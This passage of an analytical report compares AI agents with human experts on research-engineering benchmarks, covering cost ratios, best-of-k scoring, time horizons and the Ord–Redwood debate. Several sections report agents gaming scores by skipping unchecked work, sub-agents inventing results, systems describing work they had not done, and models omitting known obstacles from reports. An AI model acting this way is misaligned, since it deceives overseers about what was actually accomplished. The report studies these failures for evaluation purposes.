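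*ARC-AGI-3* argues that the problem later became more widespread. Developers can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and learn from the solutions, and can repeat this millions of times. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with the first two benchmarks, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly translated them into ARC-AGI's colours, although nobody had told it which number stood for which colour. This shows that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not how much its score or cost depended on that data.

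For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the unpublished games different from the public ones, and its official leaderboard does not accept results from the public games. An early experiment supports that decision. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game when it used a scaffold that researchers had built after studying three other public games, but it stayed at 0% on another game. These rules make it harder to prepare for particular games, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style, and the reported cost per task would not include the cost of that training.

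## Matching agents and experts on research-engineering tasks

Machine-learning research takes hours or days, compared with seconds or minutes for a person solving an ARC-AGI puzzle, and it often has no single right answer. Researchers therefore usually compare agents with experts by giving both the same task and the same amount of time. The result depends on how each side divides that time into attempts, and it can also change if researchers match the two sides by cost.

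### Tasks with a numerical score

Research engineering is the practical side of machine-learning research, such as making a training program run faster or getting better results from a small model. In a typical test, the participant receives a working but poor solution, a machine with specialised chips, and a program that scores any improvement. The test has no pass mark, because a solution can nearly always be made a little better.

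Tasks are scored in different units, such as minutes or error rates, so evaluators need a common scale before they can average the results. One option is to give the starting solution a score of 0 and a strong reference solution a score of 1. Suppose a training program initially takes 100 minutes and the reference version takes 40. An agent that reduces the time to 55 minutes scores 0.75, because it saves 45 of the 60 minutes that the reference saves. One that reduces it to 20 minutes scores 1.33. On a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences, the same results would score 0.65 and 1.76. The logarithmic scale gives a very large improvement more influence over the average.

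This design began with RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as seven automatically scored research-engineering problems designed to compare agents with human experts under time limits. That summary doesn't give RE-Bench's costs or its scores at each time limit. Those results would cover 2024 models, so RE-Bench now matters mainly for its design.

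Agents have since beaten human baselines on several tasks of this kind. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat them at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. The first task, the NanoGPT speedrun, is a public contest, and METR (2026) considers such contests useful for comparing agents' contributions with human progress over time. But the records build on the work of many people whose hours usually aren't logged, so they are a poor basis for comparing costs. METR also warns that reports of agents' contributions are biased towards successes. In July 2026 it proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure of an agent's ability on optimisation problems that researchers could also apply to RE-Bench.

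### One long attempt or several short ones

Someone with *T* hours can spend them all on one attempt, or make *k* separate attempts of *T*/*k* hours each and keep the best. Shorter attempts make less progress on average, but making several gives more chances of an unusually good result.

Suppose attempts of length *t* have an average score of *μ*(*t*), and the scores are spread around it in a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*(*t*). The expected score of the best attempt is then

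*μ*(*T*/*k*) + *e*ₖ × *σ*(*T*/*k*),

where *e*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.42 for eight. Splitting the time is worthwhile if the second term gains more than the first loses.

The table applies this to an invented agent and an invented expert with eight hours each. The standard deviation is 0.20 throughout.

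| Attempts | Agent, average attempt | Agent, best attempt | Expert, average attempt | Expert, best attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 8 hours | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Two of 4 hours | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Four of 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Eight of 1 hour | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The agent reads the code in minutes and makes most of its progress in the first hour, so it does best with eight one-hour attempts. The expert needs the first hour or two to understand the problem and does best with one eight-hour attempt. If each side gets a single eight-hour attempt, the expert scores 0.80 and the agent 0.48. If each gets eight one-hour attempts, the agent scores twice as high as the expert. The fairest comparison lets each side use its best split, and the expert then leads by 0.80 to 0.68. Splitting the time further could lower the agent's score. If half-hour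 attempts averaged 0.25, sixteen of them would give the agent an expected best score of only 0.60.

A person can't forget an earlier attempt, so best-of-*k* for people requires *k* different people. Each has to learn the task from the beginning, and the best result depends partly on who is in the group. An agent can start afresh as often as the evaluator likes. Its attempts can also run in parallel, so eight one-hour attempts take one hour on eight machines.

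Evaluators can estimate best-of-*k* scores without running every combination. When *n* runs of the same length are ordered from worst to best, the run in position *i* is the best of a random group of *k* with probability C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The estimate is the average of the scores weighted by these probabilities. For five runs that score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.40 and the expected best of two is 0.59. The top run has 40% of the weight in that estimate, so one unusual run can change it a lot.

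Choosing the best attempt also exaggerates the score if the measurements are noisy. Suppose eight solutions each have a true score of 0.50, but the measurements have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the eight measured scores will be 0.64 on average. Evaluators can avoid this error by measuring the chosen solution again and reporting only the new score.

### Equal hours and equal costs

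Suppose the expert costs $100 an hour and the agent costs $15, so the expert costs 6.7 times as much. Both also need a machine to run their experiments. If the machine adds $20 an hour to each, the totals are $120 and $35, and the expert costs only 3.4 times as much. The ratio falls because the difference is still $85 an hour while both totals are higher.

A time-matched design gives the agent and the expert the same hours and shows which produces the better result in a working day, while a cost-matched design gives them the same amount of money and shows which is the better purchase. In the next table, the agent gets as many one-hour attempts as the price of eight hours of the expert's time would buy. The table uses the same invented scores as before, so the expert's score is always 0.80.

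| Computing cost per hour, each side | Expert's hourly cost ÷ agent's | Agent hours for the price of 8 expert hours | Agent's expected best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 6.7 | 53 | 0.85 |
| $20 | 3.4 | 27 | 0.80 |
| $100 | 1.7 | 14 | 0.74 |
| $500 | 1.2 | 9 | 0.70 |

At equal cost, the agent beats the expert when computing is free, matches the expert when computing costs $20 an hour, and does worse when it costs more. Leaving out the cost of computing therefore overstates the agent's advantage, especially on tasks that involve training large models. The bell curve may also overstate the agent's performance at the top of the table, since 53 attempts are little better than eight if they all stop at the same obstacle.

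If the agent and the expert don't use the machine equally, each should be charged for its own use. Waiting also affects their costs differently. If a training run takes six of the eight hours, the agent uses few tokens while it waits, but the employer still pays the expert. The expert can do other work during the run, and charging all eight hours to the task ignores the value of that work.

Even the number of hours an agent has worked can be unclear. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 built a prototype operating system in eight days by coordinating over 1,000 other agents. Eight days is 192 hours, but the agents would have worked more than 192,000 hours in total if all of them were active throughout.

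Agents often stop before their time is up. On PostTrainBench, where agents have a fixed time to improve a small language model, testers had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue whenever it stopped early. Because equal time limits don't guarantee equal effort, evaluators should report the time and money each side used.

### Two unpublished papers and a $3,000 budget

Automatic scoring only works for problems with a known measure of success. To test open-ended research, Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data starts receiving a different kind of data. An agent tried to answer each question and write a paper, and researchers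 who wrote the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. It had $3,000 for model usage, separate compute credits, web access, and six days, including a one-day extension. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point.

The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled those the original authors started with. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and never found a new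 one. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 on the model, not counting the computing credits that paid for hundreds of hours on specialised chips. A larger budget would probably not have helped, since neither agent used even half of its budget. This fits the finding in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* that extra spending helps most when agents can check their own work, and much less when feedback is missing or delayed.

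The researchers also tried GPT-5.6 Sol on the second question, using OpenAI's scaffold, Codex. A program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with time and money left. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. It found a more realistic dataset than the first agent had, but made many of the same mistakes. It cost about $60 an hour, compared with about $9 for Opus 4.8 on the same question, so using a single hourly rate for all agents can be badly wrong.

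Neither of the graded papers succeeded, so we can't calculate a cost per success, but we can estimate how often an agent would have to succeed to be worth using. Suppose an expert needs 500 hours to produce a publishable paper, which costs $50,000 at $100 an hour. Suppose each agent attempt costs $1,200 for the model and $2,400 for three days of expert review, and that computing costs are small. The agent is then cheaper per success if it succeeds more than 7.2% of the time. Two failures don't rule out a success rate above 7.2%. An agent with a 10% success rate would cost $36,000 per success, yet it would fail twice in a row 81% of the time. But the agents made such similar mistakes that further attempts might well have failed in the same way.

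The study has limits besides its size. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and they had their own views on how to answer the questions. Several lead researchers are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, and they acknowledge that this could have affected their design and interpretation. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research.

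### Agents on real work at Epoch and OpenAI

Newer models have also fallen short of professional standards. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered their title question, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". The following month, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of the six models tested on tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that led Epoch's index of general capabilities.

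Epoch's announcement gives no costs, and we can't infer them from list prices. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. OpenAI has an interest in that comparison, but if it is even roughly right, one model can cost about twenty times as much to use as another with the same list price.

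OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

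These differences determine whether it saves money to let an agent try first, as in Patwardhan and colleagues' calculation for GPT-5. Suppose an expert needs three hours to do a task, which costs $300, while the agent costs $45 and half an hour of checking costs $50. The expected cost of letting the agent try first is then $95 + (1 − *p*) × $300, where *p* is the agent's success rate.

| Success rate | Expected cost with the agent | Change from $300 |
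|---|---|---|
| 79% | $158 | 47% lower |
| 46% | $257 | 14% lower |
| 35% | $290 | 3% lower |
| 25% | $320 | 7% higher |

The agent costs much less per hour than the expert in every row, but at a 25% success rate, using it increases the total cost. The calculation also assumes that half an hour is enough to find any mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can need substantial correction. Checking may also be getting harder. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

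OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. At $100 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $800, so the median researcher's agents would cost three times as much as the researcher.

OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing. At $800 per person per day, 40% of the staff is worth $320 a day for each member of the team, far less than the agents' list price. The two would be equal if each researcher cost $6,000 a day. This shows that the agents' cost is no longer small compared with the cost of experts. It doesn't show that the agents are a bad bargain, because OpenAI may pay its researchers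 much more than $800 a day and probably runs its own models for less than the list price.

### What a score misses

On a benchmark like RE-Bench, people choose the problem, decide how to measure success and build a starting solution before the clock starts, and neither side's cost includes that time. In an actual research project, these decisions can determine whether the rest of the work is worth doing, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment made them badly. Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks that contribute to AI research and development, in six categories, and rated how far current systems automate each one. An evaluator could use such a list to check how much of a researcher's job a benchmark covers.

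Agents can also raise a score without doing what the evaluator wanted. If the score is training speed, for example, an agent might skip part of the training that the scorer doesn't check. Best-of-*k* makes this problem worse because it selects the highest score, however the agent obtained it. Suppose 5% of attempts cheat and cheating always gives the highest score. The best of eight attempts then has a 34% chance of being a cheat, and the best of 27 has a 75% chance. An agent given 27 attempts so that its cost matches an expert's could therefore seem to equal the expert mainly by cheating. Somebody has to inspect the winning solution, and the agent's cost should include that inspection.

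Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of cheating and found no significant cases. They did find five instances where an agent working for the main agent invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which had instructions to check such work, caught all five.

A larger experiment at Carnegie Mellon University had worse results. Inc. Russia reports that researchers gave nine systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, with no time limit. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the people who supplied the problems. About 114 failed a scientific integrity check, most often because they described work the system had not done. These numbers are uncertain because GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, was also the judge, and scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

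More time did not lead to better papers in that experiment. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked for an average of 19.5 hours per problem and did poorly, while Astra had the best results with a median of 1.3 hours. Giving every system the same time limit would have affected some far more than others.

Comparing an agent with an expert working separately can also understate the agent's value, because an agent that can't complete a project may still make a researcher much faster. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up came from using its own AI. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report, so outsiders can't check it.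 But the estimate is compatible with agents failing when they work alone, since Anthropic's researchers can choose the problems and discard bad results while the agents do much of the engineering.

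## Do agents cost more relative to people as tasks get longer?

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. But a new model might reach a longer time horizon partly by using more computing for each hour of human work it replaces. If that continued, agents would first manage very long tasks at prices few employers would pay. Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025, using a chart from METR. In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, analysed METR's data in reply and found no rise in agents' costs relative to people's. To judge between them, we need to separate how relative cost changes when one agent attempts longer tasks from how it changes when a better agent replaces it.

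### Ord's hourly costs

Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would need. An agent that costs $30 on a task that would take a person two hours has an hourly cost of $15, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If horizons and the cost of reaching them both triple in a year, the hourly cost stays the same. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, each new agent is more capable than the last but costs more relative to a person. Ord thought this plausible because models had grown about 4,000-fold over seven years, while the number of tokens they generated per task had grown about 100,000-fold.

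Ord used a chart from METR's report on GPT-5 that shows the horizon each agent reached at each level of spending. METR's total bills were unsuitable because METR runs some agents far past the point where they stop improving. Both of the chart's axes are logarithmic, so moving the same distance along an axis always multiplies the value by the same amount. The human curve is nearly a straight line, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

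On this kind of chart, points with the same hourly cost form a straight line with a slope of 1, and cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each agent, Ord found the cheapest line that touches the agent's curve. They touch where the agent's hourly cost is lowest, which he calls the sweet spot. Before that point, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth and 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by 1%. Ord acknowledges that a tenth is arbitrary, but it gives him an endpoint that doesn't depend on how far METR ran each agent.

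| | Hourly cost at lower spending | Hourly cost at higher spending |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | $120 | $120 |
| o3 | $40, at its sweet spot | $350, at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13, for 45-minute tasks | $120, for two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4 | $0.40, at its sweet spot | $13, at the start of its plateau |

These figures imply that GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, or about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. An engineer would also charge $240 for two hours, but GPT-5 fails about half the time at that length, so on these figures it would cost about twice as much as the engineer per success.

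Ord found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. He concluded that there was moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, part of METR's trend depends on unsustainable growth in spending, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind the headline horizons. Employers would have to wait for prices to fall. Epoch AI argues in a reply to Ord that this happens quickly.

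### Ord's own doubts

Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's reasoning models cost so much more than Anthropic's and xAI's. Judging from METR's page, the OpenAI figures were still estimates based on the price of o1, an earlier model, so the true costs could be several times lower. He therefore warned against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. The problem could also affect his trend, because GPT-5 had the longest horizon in the table, and overestimating its cost would make the link between long horizons and high costs look stronger.

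The chart also covers few models, and some curves turn sharply upwards at the end. Ord took these upturns to mean that some agents had kept making progress but had not submitted their answers until the last moment. METR explains in its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, that the scaffold reminds an agent to submit when it has nearly run out of tokens. An agent that waits for this reminder may appear to need its whole budget even if its work was ready much earlier.

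That report includes a similar chart with tokens in place of dollars. Ord found the same correlation there, but OpenAI's models were closer to the others, which supports his suspicion that the dollar chart overstated their cost. He later described his result more cautiously, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that METR's data had given him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

### Larger tasks and a larger share of the human cost

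Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research points out that the cost of running an agent can grow for two reasons. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or its cost may be rising as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second makes agents less competitive with people.

Suppose an expert costs $120 an hour and an agent spends $1 on a one-hour task, so the agent costs 1/120 as much. If its successor spends $8 on an eight-hour task, the ratio is still 1/120, because the expert would cost $960. If the successor spends $80 instead, the ratio rises to 1/12, and another tenfold increase would bring the agent's cost close to the expert's.

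Greenblatt expects an agent's curve on a chart like Ord's to start well to the left of the human line and roughly parallel to it. While the two are parallel, doubling the spending doubles the length of task the agent can do, as it does for a person, so the cost ratio stays constant. He expects the curve to bend eventually, after which each doubling of spending adds less to the task length. With a better model, he expects the curve to shift slightly to the left and stay parallel to the human line for longer. The better model costs more at its bend than its predecessor did, but the task there is longer, so a person would also cost more.

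The difference is easier to see if the horizontal axis shows spending as a share of the human cost. The parallel part of the curve then becomes vertical. A new model that reaches higher at the same share can do larger tasks without costing more relative to a person. If it reaches higher only at a larger share, the gain depends on extra spending, which stops being worthwhile once the model costs as much as a person. Greenblatt drew these charts with invented data to explain the idea. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, although he thought the systems that achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad had probably needed a larger share.

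Studies of how the curves change between model generations give his picture some support. METR (2026) quotes McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks and solving them more reliably, with a smaller contribution from using fewer tokens. It also quotes a study of simulated cyberattacks by Folkerts and colleagues, who thought newer models had probably improved in both performance and token use. Both findings fit a curve that stays straight for longer, but neither compares the agents' costs with a person's.

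Someone in the discussion thread with Ord suggested that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. If so, a customer may gladly pay a price that grows faster than the task's length. But if a person can do the same work, the customer still has no reason to pay more for an agent than that person would charge.

### Redwood's cost ratios

Redwood measured the ratio directly by dividing the cost of agents' successful runs by what a person would cost on the same task. At each model's 50% time horizon, the ratio was about 3%, with no upward trend from older to newer models. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour for people, 3% would be $3.60 for each hour of human work, or about 1/33 of his figure for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks.

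Redwood also calculated how horizons would have grown if agents could spend only a fixed fraction of the human cost. Its affordable horizon is the longest task for which

P(pass) × P(affordable given pass) ≥ 0.5.

The first term is the agent's chance of completing the task, and the second is the chance that a successful run stays within the spending limit. A success that exceeds the limit therefore counts as a failure. The table shows an invented agent with a limit of one eighth of the human cost.

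| Task length | Chance of success | Successful runs within the limit | Chance of an affordable success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 95% | 76% |
| 1 hour | 68% | 90% | 61% |
| 2 hours | 60% | 84% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 70% | 35% |

This agent has an ordinary horizon of four hours and an affordable horizon of two hours, which is the useful figure for an employer with that limit.

Redwood found that the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost. If newer agents had reached longer horizons mainly by spending a larger share of the human cost, this cap would have slowed the growth sharply. But the growth rate doesn't show how long the affordable horizon is. If only half of an agent's successful runs on a task stay under the cap, the agent must succeed every time for the task to lie within the affordable horizon.

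### A budget for four-hour tasks

Redwood's objection to Ord's calculation is that he divides a budget set by four-hour tasks by a horizon of 1.6 hours.

Suppose, for example, that an agent costs $10 per hour of human work at every task length, so it needs $16 for a 1.6-hour task and $40 for a four-hour task. If a tester limits every run to $16, the agent will fail all the four-hour tasks, because METR's method counts unfinished runs as failures. Raising the limit to $40 lets the agent complete some of them. These successes raise the curve that METR fits to all the results, which increases the estimated 50% horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method then divides $40 by 1.6 and gives a cost of $25 per hour of human work, although the agent's actual cost is $10.

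The objection is right about what an employer would pay. An employer running the agent on 1.6-hour tasks doesn't need to spend $40 on each, but a tester reproducing the headline horizon would have to allow that much for the longest tasks.

The error can't explain the whole gap between Ord's and Redwood's figures. Dividing Ord's figures by the same 2.5 lowers GPT-5's hourly cost on two-hour tasks from $120 to $48 and o3's at its full horizon from $350 to $140, which are both still far above $3.60. The o1 prices probably account for much of the rest. Redwood also used the actual cost of successful runs, while Ord's chart shows how much an agent could spend, and many runs finish well below that limit.

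### What the 3% leaves out

Redwood's ratio excludes failed runs, which an employer also has to pay for. At the 50% horizon, agents fail as often as they succeed, so each success costs about 6% of the human cost if failed runs cost the same as successful ones, and about 9% if they cost twice as much.

Leaving out failures has less effect on the trend. By definition, every model succeeds half the time at its own horizon, so there is one failure per success for every model. Leaving failures out could hide a rising trend only if failed runs had become more expensive relative to successful ones.

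This objection applies less to the affordable horizon. An employer can stop every run that reaches 1/32 of the human cost. At the affordable horizon, at least half the attempts succeed within that limit, so each success costs at most 1/16 of the human cost, even if every failed run reaches the limit. This assumes that the employer can recognise failures at no cost, as METR does with automatic scoring. Suppose instead that an expert paid $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt at a task that would take a person 1.6 hours and cost $192. The agent's run costs $6 at Redwood's ratio and the check costs $20, so each success at the 50% horizon costs about $52, or 27% of the human cost.

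The human cost is uncertain too. In METR's small experiment on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If the human cost were overestimated by the same factors, the agent's cost per success would be 30% to 108% of the human cost, not 6%. A company whose staff already know the code might save little or nothing by using agents.

For most models, Redwood had to assume how tokens divided into input and output. It assumed an equal split, which probably affects the overall ratio of agent cost to human cost more than how that ratio changes with task length. On longer runs, more of the tokens are cheap, repeated input, so an equal split would overstate the cost of long runs by more than that of short ones. This would tend to make the ratio rise with task length, but Redwood found no such rise. However, METR may count repeated text differently for different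 models, so the direction of the error isn't certain.

METR also did not run every model in the same way. It reports that the interface it used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could not return several alternatives in one request, so the scaffold used more tokens per action. METR warns that comparing token totals between models can mislead for this reason. It also raised the limit to 32 million tokens per attempt, the highest it had used, although the gains beyond 5 million were modest. The scaffold also affects the horizon. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes with its own scaffold and less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex, but it could not use exactly the same tasks.

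METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. On a real project, much of the effort may go into finding out what the customer wants. As projects get longer, an agent that lacks this context could spend more on wrong approaches relative to what a person would cost for the same project. Redwood's data would not show this increase.

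Because of these problems, we do not know how high the cost ratio really is, especially for employers who must check the work. But the problems do not restore the case for Ord's trend, and the evidence from METR's tasks is clearly against the idea that horizons grew mainly because agents spent more relative to people.

### METR's view of its costs

METR's David Rein had discussed the question before Ord wrote, in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in September 2025. He said that METR limited its agents to about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks was at least ten times cheaper than paying an expert. He did not have exact figures, partly because of caching, but thought agents were so much cheaper than people that cost was not yet a major concern.

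A rough calculation makes his estimate plausible. In the invented bug-fixing run described earlier, 2.2 million tokens cost $1.50 with caching. At the same average price, 8 million tokens would cost about $5.50. With no caching and an equal split between input and output, they would cost $72. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour task, so even the higher figure is 7.5% of the engineer's cost. With a limit of 32 million tokens, the agent would cost about 2% as much as the engineer under the first set of assumptions and 30% under the second.

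Rein nevertheless expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to make better use of extra computing. He said it would then be important to measure success and cost together. His view is compatible with Redwood's finding, which covers only the models and tasks METR had already tested.

### One agent on longer and longer tasks

Redwood's flat ratio applies to each agent at its own horizon. As tasks get longer, a given agent succeeds less often, so its cost per success rises relative to a person's. How much it rises depends on how quickly the agent's success rate falls.

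Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would take. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours would then complete 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks. METR's results suggest that success declines more slowly than this. METR found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, while a constant failure rate would imply 52 minutes, given its 50% horizon. Success therefore seems to fall less steeply than the model predicts on tasks shorter than the 50% horizon, and the same may be true of longer tasks.

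The table applies both patterns to an invented agent with a two-hour horizon. Each attempt costs 3% as much as a human, and the employer retries until one succeeds. The second pattern uses the kind of curve METR fits, with a slope that matches GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's two horizons.

| Task length | Success, constant failure rate | Cost ratio per success | Success, METR-style curve | Cost ratio per success |
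|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 50% | 6% | 50% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 12% | 36% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 48% | 24% | 12% |
| 16 hours | 0.4% | 770% | 15% | 20% |

With a constant failure rate, the agent becomes more expensive than a person on tasks longer than about ten hours. Halving the agent's price would raise that threshold only to about twelve hours, while doubling its time horizon would raise it to about twenty. On the METR-style curve, the agent is still much cheaper than a person at 16 hours.

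Both patterns hold only if another attempt might succeed, which may not be true of the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. The employer could also divide a long task into shorter ones, which would help if the parts were independent. METR deliberately chose tasks that people can't easily split up this way.

### Agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR has since compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a problem where both can keep spending. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records in this contest cut the time to train a small model to a fixed standard from about 45 minutes to under two.

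METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind every record. METR concluded that people needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, mostly because they spent a lot of time on ideas that failed. At $150 an hour, each 1% improvement cost about $2,500. This cost had stayed surprisingly stable, so spending twice as much on people should buy about twice the improvement, at least for a while.

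METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026. For each model, it calculated an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The horizon was zero for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, became steadily more expensive relative to people as it spent more. Its progress at three levels of spending can be calculated from METR's results.

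| Spending on Opus 4.8 | Improvement | Human cost of the same improvement | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 0.12% | $300 | 0.4 |
| $3,300 | 1.3% | $3,300 | 1.0 |
| $10,000 | about 1.5% | about $3,750 | about 2.7 |

METR compares this pattern to picking apples. If an agent can reach only the lower branches, it may pick the apples there more cheaply than a person, but a second, similar agent will find few left. A person can continue to the higher branches. The speedrun's maintainer said the agents mostly adjusted settings and judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement was worth adding to the project.

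Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because METR's scaffold gave the agents constant access to 32 specialised chips. If experiments made up 80%, the model itself would account for only $2,000 of a $10,000 run, less than the human cost of the same improvement. METR left computing out of the human cost, but the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on it across 25 records. This is about $280 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 for the 24 hours of work that a typical record in their interviews required. A less wasteful scaffold could therefore make agents much cheaper, but METR doubts it would help them find larger improvements.

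The horizons also depend heavily on the estimated human cost. Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon would be only $120 if people could achieve a 1% improvement for $1,000, but $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The higher figure is more than METR let any agent spend, so it relies on the assumption that the curve stays flat beyond the tested range.

NanoGPT shows that one agent's cost ratio can rise quickly on a single problem. This is consistent with Redwood's result, which compares successive agents, each at a different task length. But it means that an agent's low ratio at its 50% horizon is a poor guide to the cost of getting much more from that agent.

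### Newer models

METR's experiment did not include the strongest models available when it appeared. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric…* lists Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 as the main omissions. It also reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 achieves similar performance with 26% fewer computing steps on average. If that saving applied to the whole bill, it would have reduced the cost ratio from 2.7 to about 2.0, so a newer model would need larger improvements to change the result much.

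*TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts on research tasks that require them to choose and run experiments. It plots their scores against total spending, with people at $119 an hour and computing at $2.50 per chip-hour. On the four tasks for which it shows this comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, consistently scored higher than people at lower cost. The two curves never crossed within the budgets tested, so Opus 5.5 had no expenditure horizon on these tasks.

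In such cases, METR suggests that evaluators choose a score and compare what the agent and the person each spent to reach it. By repeating this for several scores, they could see whether the agent's advantage shrinks as the work gets harder, even if people never overtake it.

*TasteVal* found no clear evidence that the experts would have overtaken the models with a larger computing budget. But the results varied widely, and a task with an automatic score is easier to keep working on for a long time than an open-ended project. A lack of money did not hold back the agents in the NeurIPS experiment, so a cost ratio could not measure how far they were from replacing the researchers.

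Redwood's analysis is also difficult to extend to the newest models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Without a reliable horizon, evaluators can't calculate the cost ratio at that horizon. They would need tasks that take people several days or weeks, along with the cost of every successful and failed attempt by both agents and people. Rein's prediction that very long tasks will become expensive is about tasks of this length, so METR's existing data can't test it.

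## How falling prices make a comparison out of date

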